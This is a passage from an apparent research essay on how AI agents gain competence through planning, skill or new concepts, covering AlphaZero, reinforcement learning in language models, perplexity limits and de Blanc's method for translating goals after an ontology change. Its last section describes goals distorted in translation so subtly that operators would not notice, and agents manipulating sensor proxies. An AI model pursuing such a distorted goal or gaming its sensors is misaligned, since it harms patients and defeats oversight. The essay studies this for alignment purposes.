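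The theorem still allows for planning gains, even though an agent that handles longer goals must encode a more accurate model. The theorem takes the set of states as given and states all the goals in terms of it, so greater depth only forces the agent to get the probabilities right, which is the mildest grade of change. If the hospital agent mastered goals of depth 1001, we could conclude that it knew very precisely how often fever follows a late change of dressing, but not that it had split or regrouped anything.

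An agent's model may also reach the accuracy the bound requires long before the agent can use that accuracy. A model that puts every probability within 0.01 of its true value is accurate enough for the coin-toss transition at n = 1001. If the agent can pursue only short goals because its search is poor, better search will let it pursue long ones without any change to the model. The paper notes that an agent with a good world model may still perform badly because of mistakes in planning. Braun's program is an extreme case. Its search code contained the exact rules from the start, but it scored only 1,658 points without looking ahead.

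A sharp rise in an agent's competence may come entirely from better planning if its model was already good enough. If the model wasn't, the agent will have to improve it, but it may need only more accurate probabilities in its existing categories.

### Situations that look alike

However, the hospital's charts don't show infection, so the agent doesn't see its patients' full state and the original theorem doesn't apply. Several papers from 2026 cover agents that see only part of the state.

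Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, first allows the agent to choose its actions partly at random. The result then requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that chose its side of every bet by tossing a coin would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, and its choices would reveal nothing about its world model. Cifuentes then extends the result to agents that see observations instead of the state itself. Even if every state looks the same, an agent that is optimal for these goals must encode the transition probabilities to choose its side of the bet. Afterwards it can move at random, because the goals have no deadline, and it may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has.

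This happens because the goals still refer to the true states. The result can fail when goals refer only to observations, and Cifuentes points out that if everything looks the same, the best policy doesn't depend on the probabilities. In either version, someone other than the agent listed the states, so the result still concerns accuracy.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) comes closer to the question of categories. Its agents bet on what they will observe after a given series of actions, and they only have to do well on average. One theorem concerns what such an agent must remember. Suppose two patients have the same temperature now but different histories, and the chance of a fever on the next shift is 75% for one and 25% for the other. An agent that can tell them apart will win its bets 75% of the time. If its memory is the same after both histories, it has to bet the same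 way on both patients and will win only half the time on average, a third less often than it could.

To do better, the agent must distinguish between the two histories, and no amount of search can substitute for that distinction. In the previous section's terms, the situations here are histories. An agent that doesn't distinguish between these two puts them in one category, and a more successful agent needs at least two categories.

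Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a related result for an agent that has to work in several environments without being told which one it is in. For example, the same chart might come up regularly on two wards but call for an antibiotic on one and watchful waiting on the other. A nearly optimal agent must usually have different memories on the two wards when it reaches that chart, and a perfectly optimal agent must always have different memories. But if some third response would be good enough on both wards, the agent doesn't need to know which ward it is on, however much the wards differ in other ways.

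These theorems limit what planning can explain. If an agent becomes competent at tasks that require different actions in situations its memory used to merge, it must have acquired a new distinction. But as Nayebi points out, no theorem can guarantee that an agent will make a distinction its goals never test. For example, an agent that reduces fevers on one familiar ward may never need the concept of infection.

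The agent may also lose distinctions. Nayebi shows that if two agents perform almost perfectly on the same tests and remember nothing that the tests don't require, they must sort histories in the same way. It is a strong assumption that they remember nothing else, but to the extent that it holds for a real agent, retraining on different tasks could remove old categories while adding new ones, which could easily produce a cross-cutting change.

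### How a new skill can require a new category

Whether a gain in skill leaves the transition model T unchanged depends on what counts as an action. For example, a robot arm might drop one block in five at first and only one in twenty after practice. If its actions are motor commands, each command has the same effect as before, and the arm has learned to send better ones. If "pick up the block" is a single action, its chance of success has risen from 80% to 95%, and T has changed because it includes that chance. The definition of a skill gain therefore has to refer to the finest actions in the agent's model. Planners often use coarser actions because planning a whole afternoon in motor commands would take far too long.

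Skill and planning are also hard to separate under a time limit. Moving a chess piece takes no skill, but a program that searches faster can search more before its time runs out. Braun had the program explore sixteen lines at once instead of one. At 1,000 searches per move, this made matches about eleven times faster but weakened the program by an estimated 45 points, because it chose each line before it had the results of the others. At 100 searches per move, the same change weakened it by about 235 points.

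Neither case involves a new category, but learning an entirely new skill can. *From Skills to Symbols*, a 2018 paper by George Konidaris, Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez, starts from a robot's skills and works out which categories the robot needs to plan with them. The robot can use one skill after another only if the first leaves it in a situation where the second works. To check this, it needs categories for the situations in which each skill works and the situations each skill leads to. The paper proves that a certain collection of these categories is necessary and sufficient for checking plans that use those skills.

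Suppose a warehouse robot sorts goods into food and tools, and then learns to lift things by suction. Suction works on biscuit tins and spirit levels but not on sacks of rice or hammers. To plan with its new skill, the robot needs a category for things that suction can lift, which includes some food and some tools. As with fever and infection, the change is a refinement if the robot also keeps the old categories and cross-cutting if it drops them.

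Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, study the same link between skills and knowledge. They use *affordance* to mean a situation paired with a skill that will have its intended result there. For example, a robot hand can pick up a block beside it but not one on the far side of the room. They prove that an agent able to achieve a set of intended results must have a predictive model of the part of the world those results involve. They also had a simulated arm stack three blocks, using the simulator itself as a perfect world model. Even with this model, mistakes about which skills would work led to catastrophic failures, especially when the arm had little time to search, because the planner wasted its search on actions that couldn't succeed.

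A new skill doesn't always bring a new category. If the robot already classified objects by smoothness, it could learn to use suction using that category. A skill gives the robot reason to form a new concept only when the skill works on some objects in an existing category and fails on others.

### What AlphaZero learned from playing itself

AlphaZero's network acquired concepts during training, even though the chessboard, the rules and the goal of winning stayed the same throughout. Because these didn't change, everything the program gained should be planning or skill by the definitions at the start of this section.

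*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, from 2022, found that simple functions could read many human chess concepts off the trained network's internal activity, although it had never seen a human game. Many of these concepts became readable at around the same time, while the program's knowledge of openings was also developing rapidly. Jones had wondered whether a sudden jump in rating might mark a "key insight" in Hex, but found smooth curves with no such jumps. The AlphaZero result makes those curves less informative, because a network's concepts might change quickly while its rating climbs steadily, though Hex may simply differ from chess.

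Other concepts may be unknown to people. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different network, with 270 million parameters, that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers. Those layers may contain unfamiliar concepts, or familiar ones in a form that the researchers' tests couldn't detect.

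Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to settle the matter by teaching such concepts to people. They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished the lines of play its search selected from inferior ones. They discarded most of these candidates, keeping only concepts that were both teachable and novel. A concept counted as teachable if a weaker version of the network could learn it from examples and use it in new positions, and as novel if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones.

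For each surviving concept, Schut and colleagues chose chess positions that illustrated it, together with AlphaZero's solutions. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to solve some of these puzzles on their own, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and finally tackled positions they hadn't seen. All four did better after studying the moves. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary, and with four players it is hard to rule out that the improvement came partly from getting used to this type of puzzle. Still, these players already knew the rules perfectly and were among the best in the world at calculating ahead, so an improvement from a handful of examples is what one would expect if they had learned to see something new in the positions.

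New concepts can appear even when the states, the transitions and the goal are all fixed. AlphaZero's search predicts the next position from the rules, and its categories for that purpose are the positions themselves, which never change. But to judge positions, the network groups them by features it had to learn. Any such feature is in principle a function of where the pieces stand, but it still counts as new if the earlier network couldn't easily have formed it from the features it had.

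The features come from the training loop. At each move, the search finds better moves than the network would have chosen alone, and training then adjusts the network to choose those moves without searching. Planning gains from one game therefore carry over to the next. Some of this training may only make the network's estimates more accurate or help it find good moves faster, but some seems to have changed the categories it uses to evaluate a position.

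### When "planning alone" is a coherent description

The simplest case is a trained system with frozen weights that gets more time to search. Braun's program has the same rules, goal and learned features with 100,000 searches as with none, so the whole gain is planning, however large it is.

When the weights can change, a gain is one of planning or skill alone only if the states and rules stay fixed and the system still sorts situations as it did before, both when it predicts and when it judges. The system can do this if its old categories already separate everything the longer plans need to treat differently, and if its old probabilities were accurate enough or only needed correcting. Strictly, corrected probabilities are a third kind of gain, in knowledge, because T has changed and the ontology has not. The system can't keep its old sorting if it has become good at tasks that depend on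 a distinction it never used to make.

Researchers can check part of this by giving the new system its old search budget. If its performance falls to the old level, the gain came from search. If some of the improvement remains, the network itself has changed, but it may only have learned to do quickly what it used to work out slowly. To find out whether it also has new concepts, researchers have to look at how it groups situations, as Schut and colleagues did. The check is harder to run on language models because reinforcement learning trains them to reason at length by changing the same weights that hold their concepts.

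Whether the hospital agent's upgrade is a gain in planning alone depends on whether the hospital keeps training it afterward. If its weights are frozen, the agent that looks twelve shifts ahead has gained only in planning, although stronger search can do harm on its own. If training continues, the agent will learn from combinations of treatments that nobody on the ward had tried before. Some patients with identical-looking charts will respond differently to these combinations, and if the agent can predict the differences from the patients' histories, it will lose points for as long as it treats those patients alike. Its longer plans could so lead it to the concept of infection.

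## Which kind of gain recent AI systems have made

Researchers disagree about whether training has given language models new concepts or only better use of old ones. Since about 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to teach these models to reason in writing before they answer. For example, a model writes several solutions to a maths problem, and a program gives one point to each solution with the right final answer and none to the rest. Models trained this way are much better at mathematics and programming.

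AlphaZero's network started from random numbers and acquired its concepts by reinforcement learning. A language model has already learned concepts from an enormous body of text before reinforcement learning begins, so its gains could come from using those concepts better, which researchers call *elicitation*, rather than from learning new ones.

### Solving a problem once in many attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for elicitation. It uses *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it within 64 attempts. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliably a model solves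 problems, while pass@k for a large k measures how many it can solve at all.

Yue and colleagues compared *base models*, which had only been through pretraining, with versions of the same models after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1). As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. The base models also gave a fairly high probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and often reduce the range of problems it can solve. They found that *distillation*, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, can add new patterns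 of reasoning.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, look at problems one at a time to explain how training can raise pass@1 but lower pass@256. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of its attempts and problem B in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average success rate rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts, however, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only A.

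With enough attempts, a model may also guess the right answer. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems the models had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. The base model had written at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 it had solved. On AIME, a much harder competition exam, it had done so for five of the six problems they could judge clearly, so most of these successes were not luck.

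Even so, pass@k is a poor test for concepts. Suppose one of the two hospital patients with the same temperature but different histories needs an antibiotic and the other needs watchful waiting. An agent that can't tell them apart could choose at random, and in 64 attempts it would almost certainly treat each patient correctly at least once. If training then teaches it to use the histories and treat both patients correctly every time, its pass@64 rises only from almost 100% to 100%, even though it has acquired a new category.

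A mathematical solution has many steps, and a model is unlikely to get them all right by guessing, so a base model that writes a sound solution probably has the concepts that the individual steps require. It may still lack a distinction between problems that call for one method and problems that call for another, and would then reach the right method only occasionally. If reinforcement learning supplied that distinction, pass@1 would rise and pass@k would not change at large k, which is also what elicitation predicts.

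### Where in a solution the gain lies

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a base model with four billion parameters to its trained version on 120 AIME problems to find out which choices matter. At each word or word-fragment of a solution, they used the trained model's first choice if it differed from the base model's, and otherwise let the base model write. The first choices differed at about 4% of positions. The base model solved 10.0% of the problems per attempt, the trained model 19.3%, and this hybrid 18.4%, so the hybrid achieved about nine-tenths of the trained model's gain.

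Part of that came from the first word. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its score to 13.2%. The later choices mattered more. When the researchers kept "Alright" but used the base model's own first choice at the other points of disagreement, the score reached only 14.7%.

The base model wrote 96% of each hybrid solution, so it must already have had most of what a solution requires. But solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the trained model still supplied roughly 250 tokens per solution, and it had to be run at every position to determine where its choices were needed. A new way of sorting situations could easily produce the same pattern in a model's output, with different choices at a small number of important points.

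In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found that one base model improved about as much from a fixed opening to its answers as from reinforcement learning. They made the model, Olmo-3-7B, begin its answers with a period, a blank line and the word "Okay". Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 42% to 78%, while the version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75%. In their own training runs, reinforcement learning raised the probability of this opening from 14% to 65%.

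The researchers traced the effect to the last part of the model's pretraining (mid-training), where "Okay" opened 83% of the synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning. To test whether this caused the effect, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that material and retrained the model on a smaller amount of it. When forced to begin with "Chicken", the retrained model solved 37.2% of the problems. A model retrained on the unedited material and given the same opening solved 2.4%, and in one case made up a problem about chicken nuggets instead of answering. The model had learned a careful way of reasoning from its data, and an arbitrary word could trigger it.

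This is strong evidence for elicitation in Olmo-3-7B, but it also shows that a "base" model may already have learned a lot about reasoning. If models trained by reinforcement learning wrote some of those synthetic examples, reinforcement learning may have produced the ability in one model and distillation may have passed it to another. Comparing a model with its own base version can't reveal whether this happened.

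### Features that change during training

Other researchers look for new concepts inside the network. They usually use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to represent the first one's internal activity as a combination of a few *features* from a long list. The researchers then label each feature based on the words that activate it most strongly.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, fitted one such list of features to a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12 later stages of its training, to follow each feature over time. Only about ten features changed much. Features that responded to arithmetic operators, the marks that open and close formulas, and breaks between steps grew stronger, while features for the things and units mentioned in a problem grew weaker. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format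 rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. When format was ignored, the share of correct answers rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. When the researchers artificially strengthened the same features in the base model, it did about as well as the trained one.

They also took 29 grade-school problems that a related base model got wrong with its most probable answer and that its trained version got right. The base model solved 23.5% of them in a single random attempt, 91% within 16 attempts and all 29 within 64. This shows that the base model could already find the solutions but, as the two patients illustrate, it doesn't show which categories either model used to find them.

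Longer training had a larger effect, and after 2,000 further steps the share of correct answers in any format had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues also identified features whose removal lowered the trained model's accuracy on arithmetic. Adding those features to the base model recovered only a small part of the gain, so training had also changed something about how the model sustains a calculation.

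The paper's list of features leaves about half of the variation in the network's activity unexplained, and a new concept could lie in that half. The main measurements also come from the end of the problem statement, before the model had written anything, so they might miss a concept that the model uses only in the middle of a solution. The paper describes a separate test for entirely new features but reports no results from it.

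*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) concludes instead that training built new behaviours from scratch. The study followed a mathematical model of similar size through 29 stages of training and found 13 features that were indistinguishable from zero at first and clearly present by the end. Of the four it describes, one responds to the phrase "The final answer is", one to headings that break a problem into parts, one to "we can write" before a new equation, and one to words such as "test" and "using" that announce a step.

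The evidence for that is weak. A feature tied to "The final answer is" could rise because the model starts to use the phrase more often, and the model surely learned the phrase earlier, from the millions of pages of mathematics in its training data. The researchers also fitted their list of features to the final model, so they described the early stages in the final model's terms. Like the hospital agent's label for "drug fever", a new feature may save effort without letting the model distinguish anything it used to confuse. Showing a conceptual change would require two problems that the early model treated alike and the later model treats differently because of the feature.

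The same study gives a reason not to measure ability by counting features. Training only on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts produced 35 features that grew under no other regime, including some connected with words such as "implies" and "assume". Easy problems produced five such features and medium ones four. Yet the model trained on hard problems averaged 31.9% on five benchmarks, compared with 38.1% for the one trained on medium problems and 30.9% without this training. Some of the rewarded solutions to hard problems had reached the right answer through bad reasoning, which the training reinforced.

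### Longer chains of the same steps

Nobody knows exactly what most language models' pretraining text contained, so it is hard to say what reinforcement learning added. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on computer-generated word problems. The pretraining problems took two to ten arithmetic operations to solve. A solution counted as correct only if every step and the final answer were right.

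On problems of two to ten operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, much as Yue and colleagues had found. On longer problems, it could also raise pass@128, by up to 42%. This worked when the training problems took 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could still solve occasionally. So both sides of the debate may be right about the problems they studied. Standard benchmarks resemble material that pretraining has covered thoroughly, which leaves little for reinforcement learning to add.

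Longer problems need more operations but no new kinds of operation, so the improvement looks like a gain in planning or skill. In another experiment, which comes closer to testing for new concepts, the researchers kept the arithmetic the same but changed the setting, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. During pretraining, the model saw only the simplest problems in the new setting, and the researchers varied their share of the data. Reinforcement learning could extend the model's skills to hard problems in that setting if the share was at least 1%, but failed to do so if it was 0.1% or less. In these models, at least, reinforcement learning could build on categories that pretraining had supplied but could not make up for missing ones.

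Wang, Li and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning does create new abilities. They invented four algebraic systems, including one that uses cipher letters to write movements along a line. They trained models from three families on single operations only, then tested them on chains of two to five. The original models had failed some of the test problems in all 128 attempts. After training, the models solved 22.6% of those problems at least one-eighth of the time, with an average success rate of about 60% on that 22.6%.

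The proposed explanation is that errors multiply across steps. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes five steps correctly only 0.24% of the time. If training raises its success rate on each step to 70%, the model completes all five 17% of the time. In the experiments, the success rate on whole problems correlated with the product of the success rates on the individual steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

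If this explanation is right, the new ability is a gain in skill, meaning that the model carries out the same operations on the same kinds of object more reliably. Failing 128 times also doesn't show that a problem was out of reach. A model with a 0.24% chance of success will fail all 128 attempts about 73% of the time, but in 1,000 attempts it has a 91% chance of succeeding at least once. Much of the disagreement with Yue and colleagues is therefore about the word "new". Wang, Li and colleagues allow that training may add no new knowledge. Even without acquiring a new concept, a system can go from almost never completing a task to completing it one time in six, which is a large practical difference.

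Current evidence suggests that reinforcement learning improves language models' reasoning mostly by helping them make better use of concepts they already had. That evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, and often from short training runs. Du and colleagues cite other work in which prolonged training enabled a model to solve problems it previously couldn't. Reinforcement learning could also affect the leading companies' strongest models differently.

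### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

Pretraining is the more likely source of a language model's concepts, because a model that distinguishes more situations can predict text better. But good prediction doesn't guarantee any particular concept. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a 109-million-parameter network trained on ten million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of positions. The network's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions in new solar systems.

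Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses to them. Isaac Newton explained them by a force that depends on the masses of the two bodies and the distance between them, and the same law covers falling apples and tides. To test whether the network had anything like Newton's concept, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, which it did badly. They searched for the formula that best described its answers and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. Some of these formulas did not include distance. When they gave a learner the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

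This test measures how a model generalises from a small amount of new data. If a model sorts situations by some set of states, what it learns about one situation should carry over to others in the same state, and it should be able to learn different answers for situations in different states. We want to know both what an ontology groups together and what it keeps apart, and pass@k doesn't measure either.

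Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on records of the board game Othello, where the state is the position of all the pieces. Nearly all the moves these networks predicted were legal. But when the researchers trained a network to draw the board, the result often had pieces on the wrong squares while allowing exactly the same legal moves as the real board. On new tasks, the networks tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. They distinguished boards only about as finely as their training required. A network like this would have to learn new distinctions before it could identify who was winning, however well it predicted moves.

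The result for planets depends on details of the training. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examined the same network and traced part of the problem to its input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, without indicating which symbols were neighbours. Even after training, the network represented the symbols' true positions only roughly, which made it hard to learn a force that depends on distance.

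Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the coordinates instead, and added small errors to the past positions during training so that the network would learn to handle its own mistakes. The network then fitted ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of Newtonian force. Over a short enough interval, a planet's next position depends only on its current position and the one before. A network given only recent positions has no long curve to fit, so it must calculate the next position from those.

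The two networks had the same task, but one had access to more of the past, which was enough to give them different concepts. It isn't obvious how to grade the difference. For one planet around a sun of known mass, the position and velocity determine the ellipse and the planet's place on it, and vice versa, so the two models can distinguish the same situations. But the force follows in one step from the planet's distance, whereas a model of ellipses would have to derive it from the shape of a whole orbit. If a concept counts as old only when the old model could have formed it in a step or two, Newton's force is new. The difference becomes clear when a second large planet disturbs the first, because the path is no longer an ellipse but one can still add up the forces.

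### A new construction in mathematics

Small networks can show how concepts form, but the most striking recent achievements come from much larger systems. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI system's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version for the proof checker Lean. That month, Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. This raises the question of whether inventing such a construction is a conceptual change.

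A unique game is a puzzle about colouring the points of a network. Each link between two points has a rule that, for any colour at one end, allows exactly one colour at the other. If every rule can be satisfied at once, a solution is easy to find by trying each colour at one point and following the links. The conjecture is that, with enough colours, it is *NP-hard* to distinguish a network where almost all the rules can be satisfied together, but not every one, from a network where hardly any can. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The proof implies that for many practical optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard.

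Mathematicians usually prove that a problem is hard by translating a problem they already know to be hard into it. Any such translation is a combination of older terms, and the Lean version gives that combination in full. If only short combinations count as old, this translation was new to the field, since experts had spent years on the conjecture without finding it.

But a construction is primarily something one builds, like a winning line of play in chess. A program can find a line that no grandmaster has seen by searching further with the same concepts. A construction becomes a category when somebody uses it to sort other problems, for instance into those it can handle and those it can't. Mathematicians may well do this with the Unique Games construction. Moshkovitz's remark is good evidence that the construction is original, but it isn't evidence about whether the system that found it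 sorts problems in a new way.

Unlike a chess program, a language model with frozen weights can write down a definition, give it a name and use the name fifty pages later. The name lets it treat many cases as one kind for the rest of the task, even if it previously had no short way to describe that kind. It loses the category if someone deletes the notes. More time to think can therefore give a language model temporary concepts as well as better plans, so "planning alone" describes its gains less reliably than it describes a chess program's.

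To test whether the system has kept the concept, researchers could take away its notes, give it unrelated problems, and see whether it identifies the ones where the construction helps. A system that had only searched well would have to find the construction again each time.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late 2026, the leading companies began to argue about *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which bears more directly on world models. A perplexity of four means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word-fragment as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. The logarithm of perplexity is the *loss* that pretraining is designed to reduce.

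OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) reported how well the company's base models predict unseen text, in this case its own code. It said AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. METR, which evaluates AI systems, used OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) to calculate that prediction loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. Because the measurements are of base models, the acceleration must come from the models themselves becoming better at prediction, rather than from reinforcement learning eliciting abilities they already had.

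It is harder to tell whether recent systems have new concepts. Lower perplexity shows a better world model, but the improvement may come from new categories or from more accurate probabilities in the old ones. In the earlier example, two patients have a 75% and a 25% chance of a fever on the next shift. A model that can't tell them apart predicts 50% for both, which gives a perplexity of 2. A model that can tell them apart and knows the right probabilities has a perplexity of about 1.75. But a model that already distinguished the patients and wrongly gave both a 50% chance would improve by the same amount on learning the right probabilities.

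On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that these limits change over time. They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that using it as the measure would push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

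The difference between kinds of gain supports the first and last of these objections. Searching longer with a frozen network does not change its perplexity. The gains that Yue and colleagues attribute to elicitation also come after OpenAI measures its base models. A company that had reached an agreed limit on perplexity could keep improving its systems' ability to plan and carry out long tasks, and it would have a strong commercial reason to do so. Such a limit would slow the growth of base models' knowledge, including any new concepts they get from pretraining, but leave planning and skill almost unrestricted.

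## How new concepts can damage learned values

An agent in an ontological crisis can't plan towards its goal until the states in its new world model have scores. Engineers could assign the scores by hand if they had designed the model, but probably not if the agent had learned it and they didn't understand it. De Blanc looked for a systematic way to translate the old scores to the new model.

### Translating a goal into a new ontology

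De Blanc's world models have a finite number of states, which the agent doesn't observe directly. The old ontology, O₀, and the new one, O₁, can have different states, but the agent's actions and sensors stay the same. The agent's goal is a utility function U that assigns a number to each state of O₀.

To translate the goal, the agent needs a function φ that leads from each new state to the old state it corresponds to. (This φ does the job that g did in the earlier discussion of refinement.) Unlike g, φ can be uncertain. It might match new state j with old state 1 with probability 0.7 and with old state 2 with probability 0.3. The new state's utility is then the average of the old scores, weighted by these probabilities:

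(U∘φ)(j) = Σᵢ φᵢⱼ U(i).

If the old states scored 10 and 0, the new state scores 7.

Choosing φ is the hard part. De Blanc wants the choice to depend only on how the two models behave, not on how their states are labeled. If the models are nearly identical, φ should match each state with its counterpart. De Blanc therefore adds a second function, φ⁻¹, which maps old states to new ones but need not be the exact inverse of φ. Together, the two functions should let the agent use either model in place of the other. For example, the agent can predict the effect of a step to the left directly in the new model, or it can translate its present state into the old model with φ, make the prediction there and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. With a good pair of functions, the two predictions nearly agree.

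Let T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ be the matrices of transition probabilities for action x in the two models, and A₀ and A₁ the matrices of observation probabilities. De Blanc looks for functions that come as close as possible to satisfying four conditions:

φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ,  φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ ≈ T₀ˣ,  A₀φ ≈ A₁,  A₁φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀.

This is an approximate form of bisimulation. De Blanc measures each mismatch by its *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. This is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows without limit as one gives ever less probability to something the other treats as certain. A program then adjusts φ and φ⁻¹ to make the total divergence as small as it can.

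These conditions don't include the utility function, so de Blanc's method can blur a distinction that the goal depends on. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a bisimulation keeps two states separate if they earn different rewards.

### A corridor with one more square than expected

De Blanc's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and stepping into the wall at either end leaves it where it was. It can recognize the left end and the right end, but the squares between them all look the same. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

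De Blanc ran the program ten times from random starting points and published the best φ it found. The table also applies this φ to the goal of standing on the third of the four old squares, which de Blanc doesn't consider.

| New square | Matching old square | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Second | 0 | 0 |
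| 3 | Second (0.503) or third (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | Third | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Fourth | 1 | 0 |

The goal at the right end is preserved. An agent with the other goal walks to the new fourth square, which may or may not be what its designers wanted. Suppose they chose the old third square because it had a charging socket, two steps from the left end. The socket is on the new third square, so the agent stops one square past it. But if they chose the old third square because it was one step from a door at the right end, the new fourth square is correct. Both descriptions fit the same square in the old model, and U doesn't record which one the designers meant.

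φ preserves the right end because the agent can see it. On the new fifth square, the agent always observes the right end, and only the old fourth square predicts this observation. If φ matched the fifth square with the old fourth only half the time, the divergence between predicted and actual observations would be one bit, and it would grow without limit as that probability fell towards zero. In the middle of the corridor, the old second and third squares predict the same observation, so the program can divide the new third square between them in any proportion without increasing this divergence. Only the agent's movements help distinguish the middle squares, and three new squares have to fit into two old ones.

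De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other ontology and back nearly recovers it. This holds for the two end squares, which always return as themselves, but not for the new third square, which does so only 28% of the time and mostly becomes one of its neighbours.

A slight distortion of the goal in translation is harder to detect than a complete scrambling, because the agent remains just as competent and its behaviour still looks reasonable. Nobody watching the agent stop at the fourth square, for example, would think it had broken down. If the translation scrambled the goal completely, the agent might have nothing useful to do, and its operators would soon notice.

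De Blanc rejects defining every goal by sensor readings, even though goals that the sensors can check seem safe. Designers care about the world, and a reading is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate.

### Fever with and without infection

In a refinement, φ contains only ones and zeros, so each new category gets a single old score. In a cross-cutting change, at least one new category gets a mixture of old scores, as the third square does. Learning about infection can cause either kind of change in the hospital agent.

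Suppose its ward has 100 patients:

| | Fever | No fever |
|---|---|---|
| Infected | 16 | 4 |
| Not infected | 8 | 72 |

The agent's old utility is −1 for each patient with a fever and 0 for each patient without one. If it keeps the concept of fever and adds infection, it has four categories of patient. Both categories with fever still score −1 and both without it still score 0, so the agent's value is unchanged and there is no ontological crisis.

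The translation also preserves all of that value's flaws. The four infected patients without a fever score as well as the healthy ones. If the agent learns that one patient's fever is helping to fight an infection, it can predict that lowering the fever will slow the recovery, but it will still prefer to lower it. A doctor who learned the concept of infection would change the treatment, but only because the doctor already wanted the patient to recover.

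If the agent instead starts sorting patients by infection alone, it has to translate a score for fever into scores for infection. The simplest way is to take φ from the counts. Of the 20 infected patients, 16 have a fever, so "infected" scores −0.8, while "not infected" scores −0.1. The agent now gains 0.7 by curing an infection and nothing by lowering a temperature. The hospital would probably prefer this to the value it trained.

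So a cross-cutting change can improve a proxy, but this one did so by luck. The agent no longer has any reason to help the eight patients whose fevers have another cause, even if one of them has a dangerously high temperature. The new scores also depend on how often fever and infection occur together. On a ward where nurses routinely give fever-lowering drugs, perhaps only two of the 20 infected patients would have a fever. The same calculation would then give infected and uninfected patients the same score, −0.1, so the agent would be indifferent to infection.

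### When the parts of a concept come apart

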